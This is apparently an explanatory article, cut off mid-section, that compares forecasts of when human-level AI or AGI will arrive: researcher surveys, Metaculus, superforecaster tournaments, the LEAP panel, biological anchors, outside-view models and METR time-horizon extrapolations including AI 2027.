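In 2023 Grace and colleagues emailed 18,459 working addresses and got replies from 15%. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similarly large survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts. So 15% is respectable, but the results could still be skewed if the 85% who didn't reply would have given different dates.

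To keep people from choosing to participate because of their opinions, the team described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject cannot have made up much of the sample.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Citation counts were not significantly related to HLMI dates, but the test used only about 230 respondents and could have missed a moderate effect.

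Region is the one characteristic known to affect both participation and dates. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to reply as average, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39% of the HLMI respondents whose region the team knew, and would have made up about 46% if they had replied at the average rate. Multiplying that seven-point difference by 11 years gives a correction of less than one year, toward an earlier date.

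These checks cover only public information about people. Someone who considers all talk of human-level AI silly might delete an email about the future of AI progress, and comparing citation counts would not reveal this. The checks make a large bias less likely but cannot rule one out. However, a bias that stays the same from one survey to the next matters much less for comparisons between years, because it affects both dates.

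### How much of the 13-year shift the method could explain

The most obvious possible cause of the shift in dates is the wider recruitment in 2023, when the team added four publication venues to the original two. Grace and colleagues say that people from the new venues had similar opinions. For HLMI, the 50% dates of people from the old and new venues differed by about a quarter of a year. Since people from the new venues made up 42% of those who opened the survey, they could have moved the combined date by only about a tenth of a year. For FAOL, the difference was 6.3 years, which could account for two or three years of the 48-year shift.

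A change in the regional mix could not have produced the full 13-year shift either. Even if nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia and everybody in the 2023 sample had, the gap between the regions would account for only 11 years.

Curve fitting and averaging could exaggerate a small change in the answers. To test this, Grace and colleagues compared the fixed-probabilities group's original 50% answers from 2022 and 2023 using Yuen's test, which discards the most extreme answers before comparing averages. The expected wait for HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. The surveys were about 14 months apart, so the expected date moved roughly 11 years earlier. The wait for FAOL fell by 37.5 years, with an interval of 13 to 62 years.

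The questions and formats were the same in both years, so a framing effect could explain the shift only if the effect had changed in size. Grace and colleagues point out that even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected a shorter wait (34 years) than the 2022 combined forecast (37 years). This is a demanding test because it compares the half of the 2023 sample that gave later dates with the whole 2022 sample. The difference is only three years, though, and while most of it is a real change in the predicted date, about a year is the time between the surveys.

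Together, changes in who replied and how the team combined the answers probably explain no more than a year or two of the HLMI shift. Most of the shift comes from researchers giving different answers.

### Direction, size and date

The claim that researchers' timelines shortened between 2022 and 2023 holds up well. The 50% dates moved earlier for both HLMI and FAOL, and so did the 10% dates, from 2029 to 2027 for HLMI and from 2050 to 2037 for FAOL. The unprocessed answers also moved earlier. Adamczewski reanalyzed only the 2023 survey, so there is no pooled date for 2022, but an equally weighted average of the task and occupation forecasts would also have moved earlier, because both forecasts did.

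The expected date became 13 years earlier for tasks (HLMI) and 48 years earlier for occupations (FAOL), but the expected wait shrank by a similar proportion for both. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, or 35% (37% if the 2022 wait is counted as the 38 years to 2060), and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, also 35%. It is therefore safer to say that researchers cut their expected wait by about a third than that they moved their date forward by 13 years.

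The date itself does not survive. The same survey, taken in the same month, supports all of these:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 50% date |
|---|---|
| Tasks, fixed probabilities | 2040 |
| Tasks, both formats | 2047 |
| Tasks, fixed years | 2057 |
| Tasks and occupations pooled | 2073 |
| Occupations, both formats | 2116 |

These dates span 76 years, almost six times the HLMI shift that followed the launch of ChatGPT. The surveys show that many AI researchers think machines could outperform people at everything within a couple of decades, while many others do not expect it this century.

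There is also little evidence that researchers have been shortening their timelines ever since 2016. The FAOL date moved later before it moved earlier. Of the 18 individual tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with the 2016 survey, three had moved earlier and 15 later.

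## Forecasting platforms and expert panels

Forecasting platforms and panels draw on people who make predictions regularly, and some of them reward accuracy or good explanations. By contrast, few of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had thought much about when human-level AI would arrive, and nobody will score their answers. Platform members can revise a forecast whenever they like, so a shift in opinion can show up within weeks instead of at the next survey. Platforms and panels still disagree about AGI by decades, partly because they have used different definitions.

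### How Metaculus combines forecasts

When a Metaculus question asks for a date, each person enters a curve that spreads probability over the possible dates. The site combines these into a Community Prediction, which it says is based on the median of users' forecasts, with recent ones counting for more. This method is meant to follow large changes of opinion without letting a few extreme answers move the date much.

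Giving extra weight to recent forecasts has a large effect on old questions. If n people have made forecasts, roughly √n new ones can change the result substantially. About 1,900 people have forecast on the main AGI question, so around 44 new forecasts could move its date. Recently active users therefore influence the date out of proportion to their number. As in the surveys, the date can also move because different people are forecasting. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* was designed to avoid this problem.

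Metaculus users earn scores for their forecasts instead of buying and selling as they would on a prediction market. They receive these scores once administrators decide a question's outcome by written rules. The two AGI questions can stay open until about 2200, so nobody has yet earned a score for being right about AGI. In a post by Samotsvety (2022), a team of forecasters with strong records, co-founder Eli Lifland gave Metaculus little weight on AI because the site lets anyone take part and rewards shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of the site's AI forecasters had done the equivalent of reading one long report on AI risk.

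### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus opened the older of the two questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. To qualify, a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, in which it tries to convince judges that it is human. It must also score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT's mathematics section, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

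The other question, on general AI, opened in August 2020 and is the one that people usually mean by "the Metaculus AGI forecast". It also has four conditions:

- The system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. "Adversarial" means that the judges seriously try to unmask it and the human contestants seriously try to prove they are human.
- It can control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from instructions.
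- It answers questions accurately across many fields of expertise.
- It solves interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS.

The robotics condition makes the question too strict as a test of cognitive ability. A system that could do every desk job in the economy would fail if it could not assemble the car, and 80,000 Hours notes that robotics lags behind other areas of AI. The Turing test may also be too strict. Samotsvety (2023), which used a similar test in its forecast, warned that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable.

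The question is too lax about what the system can do with its abilities, since none of the conditions requires it to carry out a project over days or weeks, or to discover anything. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* on Manifold, a site where users bet on questions, someone asked whether a rigid system that couldn't develop truly new capabilities for itself could meet the criteria. The market put a 76% chance on the first qualifying system falling short of what the question's author would call AGI, although very few people had traded in it.

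These two faults do not cancel out, and adjusting the Metaculus forecast in one direction can't turn it into a date for AGI in the usual sense. The forecast date will come after the arrival of AI that can do most remote work if robotics is the last condition to be met, but it could come before if robots improve quickly.

### The Metaculus dates since 2020

The table gives the median date for each question. The October 2022 values come from Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

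| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Years remaining (general AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About 2070 | 50 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 18 |
| Early 2025 | February 2027 | April 2030 | 5 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | 8 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 7 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 4 |
| Late 2026 | – | April 2030 | 3 |

Most of the shortening on Metaculus's general question happened before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the end of that October the forecast date had already moved up by about 30 years. Researchers' dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys, so Metaculus users changed their minds well before researchers did.

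During 2025, Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved three and a half years later, to October 2033 on the copy of the question it showed at the time. A change in who was forecasting probably doesn't fully explain the shift. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked named individuals who had each given several forecasts. It found that a number of them also moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026, after most had moved them earlier in the previous two years.

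The Metaculus median then fell quickly. It was February 2033 in June 2026, and less than six months later the latest value was 15 April 2030. That is within two weeks of the median from February 2025, although the median had risen by more than three years in between, and the date is now 22 months closer.

Their uncertainty had narrowed. In February 2025, the middle 50% of the forecast probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038, or eleven and a half years. By October 2026, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036 on Metaculus, about three years shorter. Forecasters had dropped the earliest dates, most of which had passed or were about to, and considered a long wait less likely.

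The median forecast on the weakly general question has hardly changed. It was 2028 in October 2022 and September 2027 four years later, so the expected wait shrank from about six years to one almost entirely because time passed.

### Superforecasters against experts in 2022

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours suspects that those who forecast AGI are unusually interested in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited a different group of 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Eighty were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. The other 89 were experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear and biological risks.

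The four-month tournament had four stages. Participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts, wrote down their reasoning and competed for prizes for the best explanations. Because nobody could wait decades to score the long-range questions, the organizers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to take the task seriously, but it also rewards a mistaken belief if the whole group shares it.

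For "advanced AI", the tournament used three conditions from the Metaculus general question, namely the adversarial Turing test, the expert questions and the programming problems. It replaced the robotics condition with learning Montezuma's Revenge. 80,000 Hours describes the definition as the same one that Metaculus uses, but without robotics it is easier to meet. Hadshar gives these final forecasts:

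| Group | Forecasters | Median date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

The 14-year gap is based on small samples, especially the group of nine AI experts. But the experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters when asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median expert gave a 45.5% chance that he would do so by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. For 2030, the figures were 3% and 1%.

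When the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, Metaculus users put general AI at 2040, while the superforecasters put an easier milestone 20 years later. The difference in definitions alone would have made the superforecasters' date the earlier one, so the gap reflects a real disagreement between the two groups.

According to Hadshar, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38% over the tournament's four months of discussion, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have learned from each other or just followed the group. The teams' explanations were mostly about whether scaling would continue to work. Those who expected AI sooner pointed to recent progress and the regular gains from larger models, while those who expected it later thought that those gains might stop and that AI would then need new breakthroughs.

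A follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, produced much later dates. The organizers asked directly about AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world as much as that would. The median superforecaster gave it only a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25%. Later dates make sense because this definition is stricter than the tournament's four conditions. But the superforecasters' answers were inconsistent. About 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by 2072. They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that this would happen before 2100. The second probability can't be lower than the first, since the longer period includes the shorter one.

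The follow-up had no rewards and no teamwork, which may have made the answers more careless. Still, the respondents had excellent records on near-term questions, so skill at forecasting events such as elections does not seem to prevent the wording effects found in surveys of AI researchers.

### Two forecasts from a small team

In September 2022, Samotsvety published its members' AGI forecasts, which used nearly the same definition: AI that transforms the world as much as cheap machine labor would. Its 11 forecasters gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers, then took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

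Two groups of skilled forecasters answered nearly the same question within a few months of each other. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance by 2042, and the other group gave a 13% chance by 2070. Samotsvety's members had spent more time on the subject. Most had at least read a long report on the risks of power-seeking AI, which they discussed over several weeks, and about five had some expertise in AI. They also belonged to a social circle that takes AI risk seriously. Lifland checked whether this mattered by separating out the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. They gave a 26% chance within 20 years and 77% by 2100, so involvement in the movement explains little of the gap between the two groups.

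Eight members of Samotsvety forecast AGI's arrival again in January 2023, using a different definition. AGI would count as having arrived when a system could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person from the top 5% in general knowledge who could also consult experts. Members were told to follow the spirit of the definition and ignore odd edge cases. Their average forecast was a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2041, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

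Samotsvety's forecasters attribute their earlier dates to having had more time to think, using the latest systems themselves and seeing news of large investments. They were also relying less on general rules for estimating the odds of unprecedented events and more on picturing how AI would develop year by year. But the definition of AGI changed at the same time, and passing a Turing test may be easier than replacing human labor, so nobody can say how much of the shift in dates came from new beliefs.

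Six of the eight individual medians lie between 2034 and 2039. The other two, 2050 and 2060, pull the average up to 2041, while the median of all eight is 2038.

80,000 Hours reports the 2030 figure as about 28% instead of 31%. This probably comes from Atkinson, who combined the eight forecasts differently while updating a review of timelines for the research group Epoch. Atkinson fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and took the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 28% by 2030 and a 50% date of 2043. The 90% date changed much more, from 2164 to 2104. As with the AI Impacts surveys, the far end of the curve depends heavily on the method.

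### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Samotsvety's two forecasts came from slightly different groups answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this by surveying the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes its early results. The panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

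The first wave ran in the summer of 2025 and included a question about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

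Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated this question. Among people who took part in both waves, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. About three quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

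The panel's AGI date comes from another question in the same wave. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

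| Group | Chance before 2100 that most panelists agree AGI exists | Median year, if that happens |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 2047 |

Among experts, the 25% date was 2039 and the 75% date was 2065, again assuming the panel comes to agree. Without that assumption, a forecaster who gave all the median answers would have a 50% date of about 2057. This is halfway between the conditional 50% date of 2050 and the conditional 75% date of 2065, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

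The title of the Wave 8 results says that experts and superforecasters updated their AI timelines, but the update appears in their forecasts of AI's impact. The panel has forecast the arrival of AGI only once so far. Its superforecasters' date is 13 years earlier than the one from the 2022 tournament (2047 instead of 2060), and its experts' date is four years later (2050 instead of 2046). These differences don't measure a change of mind, because the definitions and the participants also differed.

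### The "rapid progress" figure

LEAP's most disputed number comes from its first wave, in which the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

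The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that a careful respondent could answer these two questions quite differently.

Suppose that 80% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and 10% would choose it if it had not. A forecaster who sees a 5% chance of rapid progress should expect an average of 13.5% of panelists to choose "rapid" (0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 10). One who sees a 60% chance should expect 52%. Both answers are closer to 50% than the forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress. On these assumptions, an answer of 23% would correspond to a probability of about 19%.

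Forecasters might instead give the single most likely share. Then anyone who thought rapid progress less likely than not would answer 10%, whether they saw a 5% or a 45% chance of it, and readers would learn very little about their beliefs.

The LEAP team corrected the report's wording to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The team defended asking a question it could later score, and said the error did not affect the report's main findings. The team may be right that the effect was small, especially since titotal thinks many respondents probably misread the long and complicated question. If they gave the chance of rapid progress instead, the original report described their beliefs correctly by accident. Titotal proposed asking for the probability directly and keeping separate questions for scoring.

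### Why the panel's date is so much later

In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about whether AGI forecasts can be scored, Lee (2026) compares LEAP's forecast of 2050 with two others from 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects an automated coder in 2028.

Much of that range comes from differing definitions. Benaich's report does not define AGI, as Lee points out, and an automated coder has to master only one occupation. LEAP's standard covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the one that is hardest to automate. A system could surpass nearly all programmers, accountants and lawyers and still fail because it did not meet the standard for psychotherapists, for example. The system must also be on sale at a limited price, and more than half of the panel must agree that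 it qualifies. Each of these requirements can add time after a laboratory has built a system with the necessary abilities.

Definitions explain less of the gap between LEAP and Metaculus. In June 2026, soon after Wave 8, Metaculus users expected general AI in 2033, 17 years before the LEAP experts' date. LEAP's definition sets a much higher bar for professional work, but only Metaculus's requires a robot. At least some of the gap therefore probably comes from differences between the forecasters.

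The experts' professions do not seem to explain why their estimates differ from those on Metaculus. In the first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed statistically significant differences, not many more than chance would produce. Lack of forecasting skill is not a good explanation either, because LEAP's superforecasters gave nearly the same date as its experts. Interest in AI is more likely to matter. The institute invited people for their standing in a field or their forecasting record, whereas Metaculus users sought out the AGI question themselves. They may be better informed, or people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to answer.

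Forecasters also disagree about the pace of progress, even when asked about the same milestone. In Wave 8, LEAP asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take human experts at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. An automated coder would need to do considerably more than that, so LEAP's typical expert could not share Kokotajlo's expectation of an automated coder by 2028, however the two defined AGI.

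That disagreement amounts to only a few years, however. The rest of the wait, from eight-hour software tasks in 2030 to AGI in 2050, depends on how long the typical expert thinks AI will take to get from software to all other kinds of work. The panel is divided on this kind of question. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in its early forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

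## Models that calculate an arrival date

Researchers who build a model have to write down their assumptions, unlike forecasters on Metaculus, who can enter a date without explaining it. Readers can then change an assumption and see how far the date moves. In most of these models, the researchers estimate what a milestone requires, measure how much of it exists now and how fast that amount is growing, and calculate when there will be enough.

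### Biological anchors

The most influential early model, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimated when a developer could first afford the computation to train a transformative AI (TAI) system. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

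Cotra measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. One estimate includes the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons evolved, while another includes only that of one brain from birth to age 32.

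The remaining anchors assume an AI model that does about as much computing as a brain, and they use a formula:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much as a person takes in during one second. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶, ten times the estimate for the brain itself. P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second, whereas one that learns to run research projects might wait months. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and called H the biggest source of uncertainty.

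Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* gives the resulting estimates and the weight that Cotra put on each:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
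| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | All of the above are far too low | – | 10% |

To estimate what developers could afford, Cotra projected three trends. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

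If algorithms also take 2.5 years per halving, these trends add up to 1.3 doublings a year (1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2). A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so it takes about 2.6 years, or about four years once spending has reached its limit. The medium-horizon estimate is 300 times the short-horizon one, but this difference moves the date by only six to ten years.

For each year up to 2100, the model treated the chance that transformative AI had arrived as the chance that a developer could afford the computation needed to train it. This gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra expected the model to overestimate the chance in the near future, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and to underestimate it in later decades, when researchers would probably have found methods other than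 scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI earlier, to about 2040. She also raised her estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% in 2020 to 35%.

The most important change was to the milestone. In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the other sciences. If human developers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, automated developers who made the field ten times faster would need only one. Part of the ten-year move therefore comes from choosing a less demanding milestone rather than from a change of mind about the speed of progress.

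The lower bar also reduced the computation required. Cotra had believed that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would probably require long-horizon training. A model that only has to speed up AI research can learn largely from code, where feedback comes quickly. She therefore gave short horizons more weight and added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly brain size, with a horizon of about one second.

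Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. Correcting this makes the arrival date about 2.6 years earlier by the arithmetic above. She now expected profits from early systems to attract more research money than past trends implied, and AI to do some of that research. Deep learning had gone two more years without stalling. However, a few months before ChatGPT came out, language models had led to surprisingly few useful products, which suggested a later date.

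### The growth rates

Even the revised date now looks late to many forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who also wrote the story in the AI 2027 scenario, traces most of the error to the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra had said she had researched this input least. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can optimize for a narrow benchmark more easily than for general ability.

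The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Image recognition was an easy problem with few gains left, and efficiency improved much faster on the hard problems the largest models were used for. According to Epoch AI data, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, while Cotra had assumed 1.3 times. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. (The expected figure is higher than the trends above imply, probably because Cotra also predicted a burst of spending before 2025.) At the actual rate, a tenfold increase takes less than one year instead of almost two.

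In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that let AI contribute to its own development. Its median date was 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. Correcting the growth rates moved the date more than adding self-improvement had.

Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would barely have changed the result, since the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Many critics had nonetheless attacked the anchors, which do look like the strangest part of the method. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the actual weakness by arguing that a complicated model could depend on one or two loosely estimated inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research similarly pointed out that Cotra had used single values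 for growth rates that were themselves uncertain. Using a range of values would probably have increased the weight on dates around 2030.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the whole approach. He expected someone to discover a fundamentally new method well before the 2050s, when brute computation could succeed. Alexander thinks that no such method has appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the model's estimate.

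### Models that ignore the technology

Cotra's is an "inside-view" model, built from the details of how AI systems are made. "Outside-view" models start from how often comparable things happen. In Epoch AI's review of timelines, which Atkinson later updated, the outside-view dates were much later:

| Model | View | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
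| Whole brain emulation | Inside | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | Outside | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Economic phase transitions | Outside | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Count of insights | Outside | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |

Davidson's semi-informative priors model treats the history of AI as a series of failed attempts. It builds on Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success on the next attempt, after n failures and no successes, is 1/(n + 2). If each year from the founding of the field in 1956 to 2020 counts as one failure, n is 64. The rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the following year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

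However, the same rule gives the founders a 50% chance of success in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson considered lower starting chances, such as 1 in 300, which changes the formula to 1/(n + 300) and lowers the chance by 2036 to about 4%. The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is a fixed amount of research or computing instead of a calendar year, attempts accumulate faster as the field grows.

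The phase-transition model uses the number of times the economy doubled between earlier shifts to a new way of producing things, such as industrialization. The insights model extends the count of major discoveries since 1945 in a straight line and relies on a guess about what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made. Whole brain emulation means simulating a scanned human brain. Its date depends on when computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, so it is best read as a fallback if other methods fail.

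The outside-view models assign a lot of probability to waits of several centuries, because AGI might need breakthroughs that nobody has thought of. They are a useful check on enthusiasm, but they take almost no account of what existing systems can do. Davidson's model would count a year in which AI learned to program as another failure if it did not also produce AGI.

Epoch AI's staff weighted each model by how much they trusted it, giving biological anchors half of the total weight and semi-informative priors 28%. The weighted average reached a 50% probability in 2089. The equivalent date for judgment-based forecasts, including those from Metaculus and Samotsvety, was 2045. Epoch AI suggests that most of these forecasters relied on the inside view. If so, some of the shortening before 2023 may reflect which kind of argument people trusted, as Samotsvety said of its own revision.

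### METR's time horizon

Later models use a measure of what AI systems can do, rather than what goes into them, as biological anchors do. The measure was developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems try the same ones. The systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a curve fitted to these results predicts a 50% success rate. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the predicted rate is 80%.

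The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If the doubling time stays constant, then

months to a target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

If the present horizon is one hour and the target is a project of three work-years, or 6,000 hours, the horizon must double 12.55 times. At 5.5 months per doubling, that takes about 69 months. If one work-year (2,000 hours) is enough and the horizon doubles every four months, it takes about 44 months.

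| Target | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 hours | 69 months | 50 months |
| 2,000 hours | 60 months | 44 months |

Cutting the target to a third removes only 1.6 doublings, so it brings the estimated arrival date forward by six to nine months. The faster doubling time brings it forward by 16 to 19 months because it shortens every doubling.

The starting point is also uncertain, because the horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software engineering tasks with easy-to-check results than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months if each doubling takes four months. An estimate of when AI will take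 over a company's programming therefore depends on which of these kinds of task the work resembles.

### AI 2027 and the dates that followed

The AI Futures Project made the best-known use of this trend. Its forecasts concern several milestones, and press reports often quote a date for one as if it applied to another:

- The automated coder is the AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep.
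- The superhuman coder is somewhat more capable. It can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, much faster and more cheaply.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would do better with no human researchers at all than with a team of the world's best and no AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is the project's name for AGI by its own demanding standard, the level of top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

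In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent, along with a model of when the superhuman coder would arrive. One method in the model extended METR's trend. The other estimated when AI would master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the differences between a benchmark and real work. The team has said that AI advances faster in the story than in their median forecasts, though the story's timeline was close to the years they thought most likely.

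With Lifland's inputs, the time horizon method gave a median of August 2027 for the superhuman coder. After outside critics found mistakes, the corrected version, which used no new evidence about AI, gave November 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* attributes nine months of the delay to a single bug in the code that calculated how much AI was speeding up research.

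A rebuilt model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), followed on 31 December. In its three stages, AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste" (good judgment about which experiments to run), and then improves itself in an intelligence explosion. The model links time horizons to effective compute instead of directly to the calendar. As AI does more of the coding, research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and the next doubling of the horizon comes sooner. The simple formula leaves out this feedback, so it gives later dates than the full model would with the same inputs.

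Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was now late 2029, and Lifland's was 2032. In April 2026 they moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Except for the one-hour starting point, the example above uses Kokotajlo's inputs from before and after that revision. He shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four because of the trend in METR's newer measurements and newly tested models. He also made a personal judgment to cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because, as the AI Futures Project explains, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

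### Will the horizon keep doubling at the same rate?

In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticized the original forecast at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection, which the AI 2027 team accepted, was that many different curves fit the few measurements of past time horizons and lead to very different dates.

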